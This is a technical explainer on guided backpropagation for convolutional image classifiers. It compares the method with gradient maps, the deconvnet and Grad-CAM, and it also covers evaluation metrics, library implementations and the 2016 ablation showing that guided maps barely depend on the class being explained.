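# Guided backpropagation and its class-specific variants

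## Attribution maps and what makes one class-specific

Guided backpropagation is a technique for showing which pixels of an image contributed to the output of a convolutional neural network, a type of network that learns to recognise objects from labelled pictures. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced it in 2014. Its pictures are crisp and look convincing, but they hardly change when one applies the technique to a different class of object in the same image.

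Such a picture is one kind of attribution map, an array the size of the input that scores each pixel for a chosen output of the network. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, formally define the task for a network that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and returns one output $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. An attribution method picks a target class and assigns each input feature $x_i$ a contribution $R^c_i$ to that class's output. Each map is therefore specific to one image and one class. Many papers call any such array a saliency map, while others use that name only for one particular method. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, dropped the term to avoid this confusion.

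### From pixels to class scores and back

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard design. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, a filter, across its input and writes down a weighted sum at each position. Each filter produces its own grid of responses, called a feature map or channel. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative response with zero, $\max(x, 0)$. After some layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Several rounds of this end in a layer that returns one number per class. That number is the class's logit, $z_c$. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

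$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The backward pass runs from the output to the input. It starts with a 1 at the chosen logit and a 0 at all the others, then applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to each layer's values. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but for an attribution map the weights stay fixed and the computation continues to the pixels.

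At a ReLU, the true derivative passes the signal through where the unit was active in the forward pass and sets it to zero where the unit was inactive. This zeroing is called the forward mask. At a max-pooling layer, the signal goes only to the position that held the maximum.

### The gradient map, and why it looks noisy

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took this derivative as a map in its own right. They began with a linear classifier, whose score is $w_c^T I + b_c$ for an image $I$. There the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function with weights

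$$w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour image has three such derivatives per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's score. A small change to a high-scoring pixel changes the logit a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object. Computing the map takes one backward pass.

This definition has two limits. Ancona and colleagues point out that the absolute value hides whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class. The derivative also describes the effect of tiny changes around the image, not the total effect of a feature. They illustrate this with a model of future capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10 regardless of the amounts invested, but if someone puts 1,000 into the first investment and 1 into the second, the first supplies 1,050 of the final 1,060.

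Gradient maps also look grainy, with bright specks scattered over the object and often the background. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists the explanations proposed by then. The noise might accurately reflect what the network does. It might come from ReLU and max-pooling, which make the score piecewise linear, so its derivative jumps between pieces. Or the score might saturate, which leaves important features with small derivatives.

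Later work traced much of the grain to a more mechanical cause, the downsampling inside the network. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the fine-grained variation in the gradient as it passed back through each layer of a ResNet50, a common image classifier, and found that it jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend, and the trend changed clearly when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. Stride, which means moving a filter several pixels at a time, has a comparable effect. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves two pixels at a time across a 16 × 16 image of ones. Each pixel meets exactly one weight, so although the image is blank, the gradient of the summed output has a regular pattern, with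 −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three.

Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that it still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well. Much of the speckle therefore carries little information about the picture or the class, and a method can clean it up without making the map any more specific to a class.

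### The deconvnet and its switches

Zeiler and Fergus instead wanted to see what pattern in an image excites a single feature map inside the network. Their deconvnet runs the network's operations in reverse. They keep one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, then repeatedly unpool, rectify and filter until they reach the pixels. Max-pooling has no exact inverse, so during the forward pass they store the position of each maximum in "switches", and unpooling puts each value back at its stored position. Rectifying applies a ReLU to the signal as it travels back toward the pixels, and filtering uses the same filters as the forward pass, flipped. Zeiler and Fergus note that the switches are specific to the image, so the reconstruction resembles a small piece of it.

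Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient and found that the two differ only at the ReLU. They agree at convolutions and at max-pooling, where the deconvnet's switches do the same thing as the derivative. Suppose a unit had a forward input of −2 and receives a backward signal of 3. The gradient blocks the signal because the unit was inactive, but the deconvnet passes it because it is positive. If the forward input was 5 and the backward signal is −1, the gradient passes the −1 and the deconvnet sets it to zero. This zeroing of negative signals is the backward ReLU, and guided backpropagation applies it together with the gradient's forward mask.

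### Four properties of a map

Guided backpropagation can produce nearly the same map for different classes. The example that made this problem familiar comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which compares a classifier's maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer", a breed of dog, on a photograph of a cat and a dog. The two maps are nearly identical, and each picks out both animals in fine detail.

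An attribution map can have four distinct merits. It is *sharp* if it shows pixel-level detail. It *covers the foreground* if its high scores fall on the objects and not on the background. It has *class sensitivity* if it changes when a different class is explained for the same image. It has *class localisation* if the map for a class highlights the objects of that class and not the others. The guided map for "tiger cat" is sharp and covers the foreground. It lacks class sensitivity, since the map for "boxer" looks the same, and class localisation, since it highlights the dog as well as the cat.

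A map can be class-sensitive without localising the class. For example, it could move from the sofa to the curtains when the target class changes from cat to dog, and mark neither animal. A photograph with a single object tells us very little about class sensitivity, because even a map that ignores the class will land on the only object there. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) compares several methods on a picture of an indigo bunting and one of a saxophone, and finds guided backpropagation the sharpest. This finding may well be right, but the comparison could not have revealed a lack of class sensitivity, because it includes maps only for each image's own class.

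### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to produce maps that depend on the class, though these maps are less sharp. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to features such as object parts and still keep a rough layout of the image. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions.

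The method first computes the true derivative of the logit $z_c$ with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$. It then averages these derivatives over all positions, which gives one weight per feature map:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Finally it adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

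For VGG-16, a widely used classifier, the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. The final ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues report that without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

In an invented example, an image has two cells, with the cat on the left and the dog on the right, and the layer has three feature maps. One responds to cat ears (4 on the left, 0 on the right), one to dog muzzles (0 and 4), and one to fur (4 and 4). If the weights for "cat" are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.5, the weighted sum gives a cat map of 4 on the left and 1.2 on the right. If the weights for "dog" are −0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the dog map is 1.2 on the left and 4 on the right. Only the weights depend on the class; the feature maps are the same in both cases. The separation is imperfect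 because fur counts toward both classes, so some of the dog remains in the cat map.

### Logit or probability

That leftover depends on which output one explains. Simonyan and colleagues and the original Grad-CAM both use the logit, which scores a class without regard to its rivals. A softmax probability depends on all the logits at once. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out its derivative, which one can rearrange as

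$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

If a pixel or unit $x$ raises every logit by the same amount, every bracket is zero and $x$ contributes nothing. The logit's own derivative still includes this shared effect, however large it is.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, carries the result over to whole maps. Before the closing ReLU, Grad-CAM on the probability equals a weighted sum of differences between the target's logit map and each rival's:

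$$E^{\text{prob}}_c = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E^{\text{logit}}_c - E^{\text{logit}}_k\right)$$

In the toy example, with cat and dog as the only classes, the difference is 2.8 on the left and −2.8 on the right. The contribution from fur cancels, and the dog no longer counts as evidence for cat. Cai shows the same effect in a real network, ResNet-18, where the logit version of Grad-CAM for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer and the probability version does not.

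Another argument against logits is that adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two networks can make identical predictions and still have different logit maps. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network made by adding the same term to every logit, where the term depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. The change badly distorted the logit-based Grad-CAM maps but left the probability-based maps the same.

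Probability maps, however, fade when the network is almost certain, because $p_k$ is then close to zero for every rival. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 labels a picture "axolotl" with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and the logit map highlights the animal but the probability map does not. For this reason Lerma and Lucas, who generally favour probabilities, accept that Grad-CAM may work better with logits. Cai proposes explaining the sum $z_c + \ln p_c$, which adds the differences from rivals to the logit map, so the logit map remains when those differences fade. Simonyan and colleagues chose logits for a different reason. They were generating artificial images to typify a class, and a probability can rise simply because the rivals' scores fall. This dependence on rivals is unwanted when generating an image of a typical goose, but it is needed to explain why the network answered "cat" and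 not "boxer".

Cai's identity holds because averaging the derivatives is linear. Guided backpropagation also applies a ReLU on the backward pass, which is not linear, so starting it from a probability does not in general give the difference between the guided maps of two classes. In a network with only two classes, the formula makes the probability gradient for one class the negative of the gradient for the other. Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues did, then makes the two maps identical, even with an unmodified backward pass.

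### Measuring localisation and similarity

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. For a class that is present in the image, one finds the highest point on that class's map. The point is a hit if it falls on an object of the class and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is hits divided by hits plus misses, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. Zhang and colleagues also counted points within 15 pixels of an object as hits, so as not to penalise coarse maps.

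The baseline for scores in this game is always pointing at the centre of the image, which scores 69.5% on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of everyday scenes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a difficult subset, in which the named class fills less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. Always pointing at the centre scores 42.6% on this subset.

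The game uses only a single point, while overlap measures also measure extent. One keeps the pixels above a threshold, draws a box around them, and divides the area this box shares with the true box by the total area the two cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and a common rule counts 0.5 or more as correct. With a mask, which is a pixel-accurate outline of the object, the same ratio can be computed without boxes. The result depends on the threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues set it at 15% of the map's maximum and boxed the largest connected piece, while Zhang and colleagues set it at a multiple of the map's mean, tuned for each method.

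Overlap and pointing tests can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues tested their method, Excitation Backprop, with and without a step that subtracts a map for "not this class". On the difficult photographs, with GoogleNet, the subtraction raised pointing accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3%. On a test of placing a box around the dominant object, it raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%, because the map shrank to the most distinctive part of the object. A good box score on single-object photographs is mostly evidence that the map covers the foreground.

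The share of mass inside the object uses every pixel and needs no threshold. For a map $M$ with no negative values and an object that occupies the pixels $O$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in O} M_i}{\sum_i M_i}$$

If a map is flat, the share of its attribution that falls on the object equals the fraction of the image that the object fills. A share of 0.4 is therefore poor for an object that fills 40% of the image but good for one that fills 5%.

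To compare the maps of two classes directly, which none of these measures does, one can treat each map as a list of numbers and compute the cosine of the angle between them, or their rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two maps order the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues used rank correlation to compare maps with the results of covering up patches of the image, and it works equally well for comparing the "tiger cat" map with the "boxer" map. A value near 1 means low class sensitivity, but a value near 0 shows only that the maps differ, as two maps of random noise would. The result also depends on whether one keeps the signs. The two-class probability gradients above have a rank correlation of −1 with their signs and 1 after taking absolute values.

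## The guided backpropagation rule of 2014

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) developed guided backpropagation to look inside an unusual network that had no max-pooling. They present the method in the last part of *Striving for Simplicity*, after examining how much of the standard design an image classifier needs. They replaced each max-pooling layer with a convolutional layer of stride 2, which shrinks the grid as pooling does but uses learned weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best such network misclassified 9.08% of the test images, compared with 9.74% for the pooled network it was based on. Because the replacement also adds weights, they trained another network with both the extra convolutions and the pooling. Its error was 9.31%, so pooling seemed unnecessary.

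They then trained a larger network of this kind, with 12 convolutional layers, on ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes. Its top prediction was wrong for 41.2% of the validation images, compared with 40.7% for the 2012 network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, which has about six times as many parameters. Thoroughly comparing pooled and unpooled networks at this scale would have taken too much computing, so they examined what this one had learned.

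### Why the deconvnet failed

The deconvnet was the obvious tool, but it relies on switches, which a network without max-pooling does not have. Switches tie a reconstruction to one photograph, so a deconvnet without them could in principle show what a filter responds to in general. Springenberg and colleagues obtained clear patterns this way for each filter in the first three layers, but no sharp or recognisable structure in the higher layers.

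"Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" explains that a unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, so the weights alone are enough to draw it. A unit in a high layer might respond to a dog's face at many sizes and angles, so no single picture represents them all. The backward pass therefore needs information from an actual image to determine which one to draw.

The ordinary gradient has this information even without pooling, because its forward mask records which ReLU units the image activated. Springenberg and colleagues therefore kept the deconvnet's backward ReLU and added the gradient's forward mask. They described the pattern of active units as a replacement for the switches. They called the method "guided" because, unlike ordinary backpropagation, it also uses a signal from the higher layers to determine which values pass backward. A 2016 comparison that examined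 the rule's components called the same pair of masks DeSaliNet.

### The three rules at a ReLU

Let $a_i$ be the value that entered ReLU unit $i$ in the forward pass (its pre-activation), and let $g_i$ be the signal that arrives at the unit from above in the backward pass. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The three methods send these signals on towards the pixels:

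$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gradient:}\quad & r_i = g_i \,\mathbb{1}[a_i > 0] \\
\text{deconvnet:}\quad & r_i = g_i \,\mathbb{1}[g_i > 0] \\
\text{guided backpropagation:}\quad & r_i = g_i \,\mathbb{1}[a_i > 0]\,\mathbb{1}[g_i > 0]
\end{aligned}
$$

For a layer of four units, the rules give:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming signal | −1 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
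| Gradient passes | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only unit 3 was active and also receives a positive signal, so it alone survives under guided backpropagation.

The table uses the same incoming signal for all three methods, but in a deep network they share a signal only at the topmost ReLU layer. Below that, each method receives a signal that its own rule has already altered, and the differences build up from layer to layer. The final guided map can still contain negative values because there is no ReLU between the image and the first convolution.

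### Which paths survive

The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, and the forward mask removes every path that runs through an inactive unit. Guided backpropagation keeps a path only if every hidden unit on it was active and received a positive total backward signal.

A pixel can raise an output by strengthening a feature that supports it or by weakening a feature that counts against it. The gradient includes both effects, but guided backpropagation leaves out the second, as Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023) explain in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*. Suppose a pixel has a weight of −2 into an active unit, and that unit has a weight of −3 into the logit. This path adds their product, 6, to the pixel's gradient. In guided backpropagation, the backward ReLU sets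 the −3 signal reaching the unit to zero, so the path adds nothing to the pixel's value. A pixel can get a positive value only if at least one path to it has active units and positive derivatives all the way.

Negative weights can still reduce a unit's signal to as little as zero, but not below it. If a unit feeds two active units above it with weights of 3 and −2, and both of those units carry a signal of 1, the lower unit receives 3 − 2 = 1 and passes it on.

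Joshi and Guerzhoy defend the omission by arguing that countless features are absent from any image and only a few are present, so evidence from absence is less useful to display. That is reasonable if one wants to see which features the network found, but less so if one wants to know why the network answered "cat" and not "dog". In the cat-and-dog example above, the weights for "cat" were −0.2 for muzzles and 0.5 for fur. If the backward pass sends these weights down as signals, the backward ReLU changes the −0.2 to zero and leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so the dog's fur still enters the cat map and nothing from the muzzle offsets it. A later proof relates guided maps to a partial recovery of the image itself.

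### Why the map is not a gradient

Springenberg and colleagues state that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient, and call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient. The documentation of TorchRay, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, uses the term "pseudo-gradients". *When Explanations Lie* describes modified backpropagation methods in general as sending back a custom relevance score instead of the gradient.

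One might still hope that the guided map is the gradient of some other function, a cleaned-up relative of the network. With a single hidden layer, it is. Delete every hidden unit whose weight into the logit is negative, and the true gradient of what remains equals the guided map. With two hidden layers this can break down, as a small network with two pixels shows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), & h_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \\
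k_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 + h_2 + 5), & k_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2 - 3), \\
z &= k_1 + k_2
\end{aligned}
$$

For small positive pixel values, every unit is active except perhaps $k_2$, which switches on when the pixels cross the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 3$. While $k_2$ is off, the signals reaching $h_1$ and $h_2$ are −1 and 1, so the gradient is (−1, 1) and the guided map is (0, 1). Once $k_2$ is on, the signals are 1 and 2, so the gradient and the guided map are both (1, 2).

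Along the line from the image (1, 1) to the image (0.5, 2), $z$ rises from 5 to 6.5. The gradient on either side of the line gives the same rise of 1.5. If the guided map were a gradient, its values on one side would imply a rise of 1 and its values on the other a rise of 1.5. No continuous function can rise by both amounts between the same two points, so the guided map is not the gradient of one.

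Unlike a derivative, a guided value therefore does not predict how much the logit changes when a pixel changes slightly, so one cannot check the map by changing pixels and measuring the logit.

### The comparison in the paper

Springenberg and colleagues needed switches to compare guided backpropagation with the deconvnet, but their network had none. They therefore replaced the stride in the trained ImageNet network with 2 × 2 max-pooling, without retraining it. They then used the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation to draw maps for strongly activated units. In the highest layers, guided backpropagation produced equally good pictures with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them.

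They noted that this test may have been unfair to the deconvnet, even when it had switches, because the network had never learned to work with max-pooling. As a control, they used Caffenet, a reference network trained with pooling from the start, and compared pictures for the most active unit in its last layer on four images. The guided pictures were again cleaner than the deconvnet's. The late addition of pooling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though four images are a small sample.

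The authors made all of these judgements by eye. They gave no score for how well a map matches an object and never measured class localisation. They wanted to visualise what units in the higher layers respond to and to get a "first impression" of how well a network without pooling allows approximate inversion. For that purpose, a picture that reproduces recognisable parts of the photograph is a success. Finding out which pixels favour one class over another requires a different standard, because a faithful copy of the whole photograph would not show this.

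Some of the pictures explain class scores, because the units in the layer before the softmax are the logits. But Springenberg and colleagues chose only the most active unit in that layer, which corresponds to the class the network ranks first, so the comparison could not reveal a lack of class sensitivity.

Later users applied the method to decisions in the same way. Joshi and Guerzhoy built a classifier that decides which of four orientations a photograph is in, and used a variant of guided backpropagation to find out how it decides. In an indoor scene that the network oriented correctly, the map outlined a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph that it judged upright, the map outlined a wine glass, and they suggested that the network had mistaken the glass for a lamp. They rightly call such readings "necessarily speculative". Their network started as a copy of VGG-16 trained to recognise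 objects, so its filters probably responded to the outline of a glass whichever orientation the network chose. A simple check would have been to compare the map for "upright" with the maps for the other three orientations. If the glass stood out equally in all four, its presence in the map for "upright" would explain little about the mistake.

### Overriding the ReLU in practice

Software frameworks compute gradients automatically, so a library that offers guided backpropagation has to change the gradient at each ReLU. Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, does this with hooks, functions that run during the backward pass. It attaches a hook to every ReLU module and removes them all when the map is finished. For guided backpropagation, the hook sets negative values to zero after the forward mask has been applied, while for the deconvnet it sets negative values to zero in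 the signal from before the mask. A single true-or-false setting switches between the two methods. Captum also has a version for a single hidden unit, which is closer to the aim of the 2014 paper.

The most common problem in PyTorch arises when a network applies ReLU through a function call in the forward computation instead of a module, which is a component stored in the network. The hook can attach to a module but not to a function call. Captum's *FAQ* therefore lists guided backpropagation among the methods that do not work properly with functional ReLUs. It also rules out networks compiled with PyTorch's JIT, because they do not support hooks.

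This can fail without raising an error. Captum displays its message about setting hooks before it searches for ReLU modules, so the message appears even if there are none. The user then gets an ordinary gradient map labelled as guided backpropagation. If a network mixes modules and function calls, the rule applies at only some layers. In *Guided backprop*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a programmer proposed replacing all the function calls with one shared ReLU module, but was unsure how to check whether the result behaved as expected. As a partial check, the user can also compute the ordinary gradient map. If the two arrays are identical, the override almost certainly never ran.

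Other libraries find the ReLUs differently and miss different things:

- TorchRay temporarily replaces PyTorch's own ReLU function while a block of code runs, which avoids the need for modules.
- MONAI, a library for medical imaging, replaces every module whose name contains "relu". An ordinary ReLU stored under the name "act" escapes. A leaky ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through, would be replaced if its name contained "relu", and since MONAI puts in a standard ReLU, the network's prediction could change too.
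- SignXAI copies a TensorFlow model and swaps the activation only in layers whose activation is exactly the framework's standard ReLU function.

Implementations also differ slightly in the rule itself. The formula in TorchRay's documentation passes a positive signal only where the pre-activation is above zero, but its code also passes one where the pre-activation is exactly zero. This rarely matters in a photograph, but it could matter in a blank region if the filters have no constant term. Different libraries may therefore produce different maps for the same network and image.

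### Shortcuts and smooth activations

The 2014 network was a simple chain of layers. Many later networks, such as the ResNet family, have residual connections, or shortcuts, which add a block's input to its output. In the backward pass, the signal goes down through both the block and the shortcut, and the two parts add up where they meet. Suppose 2 arrives by the shortcut and −1 through the block. Applying the backward ReLU after the addition, as happens when a ReLU lies just below the meeting point, gives 1. Applying it to each part separately gives 2. The original rule gives no reason to prefer either, and if one overrides only the ReLUs, their positions in the network determine the result. In designs with no ReLU on the shortcut, negative signals can travel along it past the whole block.

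The method still produces attractive pictures on such networks. Grün and colleagues applied it to AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, using photographs of a wombat and a space shuttle, and observed that networks with lower error rates had more sharply focused maps. The four networks also differ in depth, in how they shrink the image and in whether they have shortcut connections. Any of these differences could change how a guided map looks, so results from two photographs don't establish that better recognition produces sharper maps.

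Activations other than ReLU raise a more basic problem, because the forward mask treats each unit as either on or off. GELU, a smooth activation common in newer networks, multiplies its input $a$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. It has no off state, since it returns small negative values for negative inputs and its slope is negative below about −0.75.

Captum leaves a GELU's derivative unchanged, so a network whose only activations are GELUs gets a plain gradient map. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* notes that the method makes sense for models that contain ReLUs. TorchRay uses ordinary backpropagation by default for new kinds of layer, though its developers caution that this may be inappropriate. The Olympus library lets the caller replace the default activation type, ReLU, with another.

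Extending the rule to GELU requires choices that do not arise with ReLU. Take a GELU unit with a pre-activation of −1, where the slope is about −0.083, and an incoming signal of −3. Multiplying the signal by the slope gives the true gradient, about 0.25. Removing negative signals after this multiplication lets the 0.25 pass, while removing them before it gives 0. The order makes no difference for ReLU because its slope is never negative. One could also block every unit whose pre-activation is below zero, which again gives 0 here, but this would discard signals at units that still affect the output. These versions can produce different maps for the same network, and none is the agreed standard.

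## Which part of the rule does what: the comparison of 2016

In a network with max-pooling, a guided map depends on the forward mask, the backward ReLU and the switches. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi turned each of these on and off separately to see how it affects the map. They also checked whether the map changed when they explained a different unit for the same image, a test missing from the 2014 paper.

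### Eight ways to run a network backwards

Mahendran and Vedaldi pair each layer of the network with a reversed layer. The forward layer takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$, along with information $r$ about the computation. The reversed layer takes a backward signal $\hat y$ and the stored $r$, and returns a signal $\hat x$ of the same shape as the layer's input. Applying the reversed layers in sequence takes a signal from a chosen unit back to an image.

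Ordinary backpropagation is one way to build these partners. For a layer $\phi$ it gives

$$\hat x = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\langle \hat y, \phi(x)\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies two arrays entry by entry and adds up the products. The formula seems to require the whole input $x$, but the common layers require much less. A convolution requires nothing, because it is linear and its derivative is the same for every input. A ReLU requires only the forward mask, and max-pooling requires only the switches. Mahendran and Vedaldi call this minimal record the *bottleneck information*. In a network made of these layers, a photograph can affect its own gradient map only through the masks and switches.

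The 2016 comparison also varied how the max-pooling and ReLU layers are reversed. A reversed max-pooling layer can use the switches, or ignore them and put each value at the centre of its neighbourhood. A reversed ReLU can apply the forward mask, the backward ReLU, both or neither. Together, these options give eight reversed networks, three of which have names and use the switches. SaliNet applies only the forward mask and is the gradient, DeConvNet applies only the backward ReLU and is the deconvnet, and DeSaliNet applies both, as guided backpropagation does.

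DeSaliNet can still differ from guided backpropagation in one detail, which is how it treats the layers in AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, that rescale each response according to its neighbours. For most of their pictures, Mahendran and Vedaldi had DeSaliNet skip these layers on the backward pass instead of using the layers' derivative, and they found that this made little difference.

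### What each choice does to the picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi first applied all eight versions to an image of a trilobite, an extinct sea animal, starting from the most active unit in the last pooling layer. Only the four versions with the backward ReLU recovered the animal's edges. Switches made the result only slightly clearer. The version with both masks and no switches still had recognisable structure, and they thought it arguably crisper than the deconvnet's picture, which did use switches. They concluded that sharpness depends mainly on the backward ReLU, then on the forward mask, and least on the switches. They judged this by eye, but it fits Springenberg and colleagues' earlier finding that guided pictures were just as good without switches.

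The backward ReLU matters so much because it preserves what Mahendran and Vedaldi call polarity. A filter that responds to a change from dark to light adds that same change to the map if its backward signal is positive, and a change from light to dark if the signal is negative. Suppose two similar filters both respond to the same contour, and their backward signals are 2 and −2. In the gradient map, their contributions largely cancel. With the backward ReLU, only the first filter contributes, so the contour appears with the correct side dark.

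Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this to a known property of the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves that each have a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Replacing the amplitudes with random numbers while keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image visible. Masks and switches likewise record where features occur but not how strong they are. A ReLU unit has the same value in the forward mask whether its input is 0.3 or 30.

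The trilobite pictures can't show which rule separates an object from its background, because a unit in the last pooling layer depends on only part of the image, and its map fades towards the sides whatever the image contains. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore also mapped the highest logit, which depends on the whole image. The gradient and DeSaliNet emphasised the foreground, such as people's faces, while the deconvnet's response was almost uniform. All three methods use switches, but only the deconvnet lacks the forward mask, so Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the separation to the mask.

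| Rule at a ReLU, with switches | Name | Clear contours | Logit map favours the foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward mask | SaliNet (gradient) | no | yes |
| Backward ReLU | DeConvNet | yes | no |
| Both | DeSaliNet | yes | yes |
| Neither | none | no | not reported |

The two masks thus account for two merits of a guided map, its sharp contours and its coverage of the foreground, neither of which is related to the class.

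### Replacing the explained unit

A reversed network has two inputs, so one can write its map as

$$M = \phi^{\dagger}(e, r)$$

Here $e$ is the selector, which marks the unit to explain, and $r$ is the bottleneck information from the forward pass. If the map describes the selected unit, it should change when $e$ changes and $r$ stays the same.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the resulting masks and switches fixed. They then drew maps with three selectors: the most active unit, another unit chosen at random from those that still gave a non-zero image, and a mixture of all the units with random non-negative weights. They did this for the gradient, the deconvnet and DeSaliNet, at both the last pooling layer and the logits. The choice of selector barely changed the maps, especially at the logits. Even a random mixture of the thousand class scores, which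 represents no particular class, gave a map much like the one for the network's top class.

The bottleneck information can dominate like this because there is so much of it. In VGG-16, the forward mask of the first convolutional layer alone holds 64 yes-or-no entries per pixel, one for each unit, while the selector only picks one logit out of a thousand.

Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how much of the photograph this information preserves by training other networks to reconstruct the image from the original network's output and different parts of the bottleneck. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the masks. With both, it was 46% lower than with the masks alone and 15% lower than with the switches alone. The switches therefore hold more usable information about the image than the masks do, even though they add least to the sharpness of a map. A trained network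 can learn to use stored positions in ways that the fixed backward pass cannot.

The test also undermines the way Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet. To find out what a unit responds to, they searched a large collection for images that strongly activate it, then used the deconvnet to draw a picture from each one. If a unit responds to dog faces, the search returns photographs of dogs, and a reversed network that ignores the selector will still draw a dog. The picture then seems to show what the unit responds to, mostly because the search chose photographs of dogs. The artificial images that Simonyan and colleagues generated to typify a class do not have this problem, because they start without a photograph and the masks and switches change at every step as the image changes.

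The result for the plain gradient is less certain than the result for DeSaliNet. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, drew maps of a tabby cat for several randomly chosen logits of VGG-16. The deconvnet and guided maps hardly changed, but the gradient map changed greatly. Nie and colleagues present this as confirming Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had found that the gradient map barely changed either. The 2016 and 2018 papers agree on guided backpropagation. Their conflict over the gradient may come from using different networks and images, or from judging by eye, since two grainy maps can share a blurry outline while their individual pixels differ. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, which Vedaldi co-authored, later introduced a metric for class sensitivity.

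### Outlining the main object

A map that ignores the selector could still be good at finding whatever object the image contains. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this on the task of separating the main object from the background in 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Guillaumin, Küttel and Ferrari had obtained outlines of the objects from human annotators for *ImageNet Auto-Annotation with Segmentation Propagation* (2014). They had picked ten random images from each of 446 classes of animals and instruments and discarded 184 images without a good outline, which left 445 classes.

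For each photograph, Mahendran and Vedaldi started the backward pass at the class with the strongest response and took the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. They gave this map to GrabCut, an algorithm that starts from a rough guess at the foreground, models the colours inside and outside it, and uses those models to redraw the boundary. They used 98 outlined images to tune this procedure but did not train the networks further. As a baseline, they gave GrabCut the same blurred spot for every image instead of a map.

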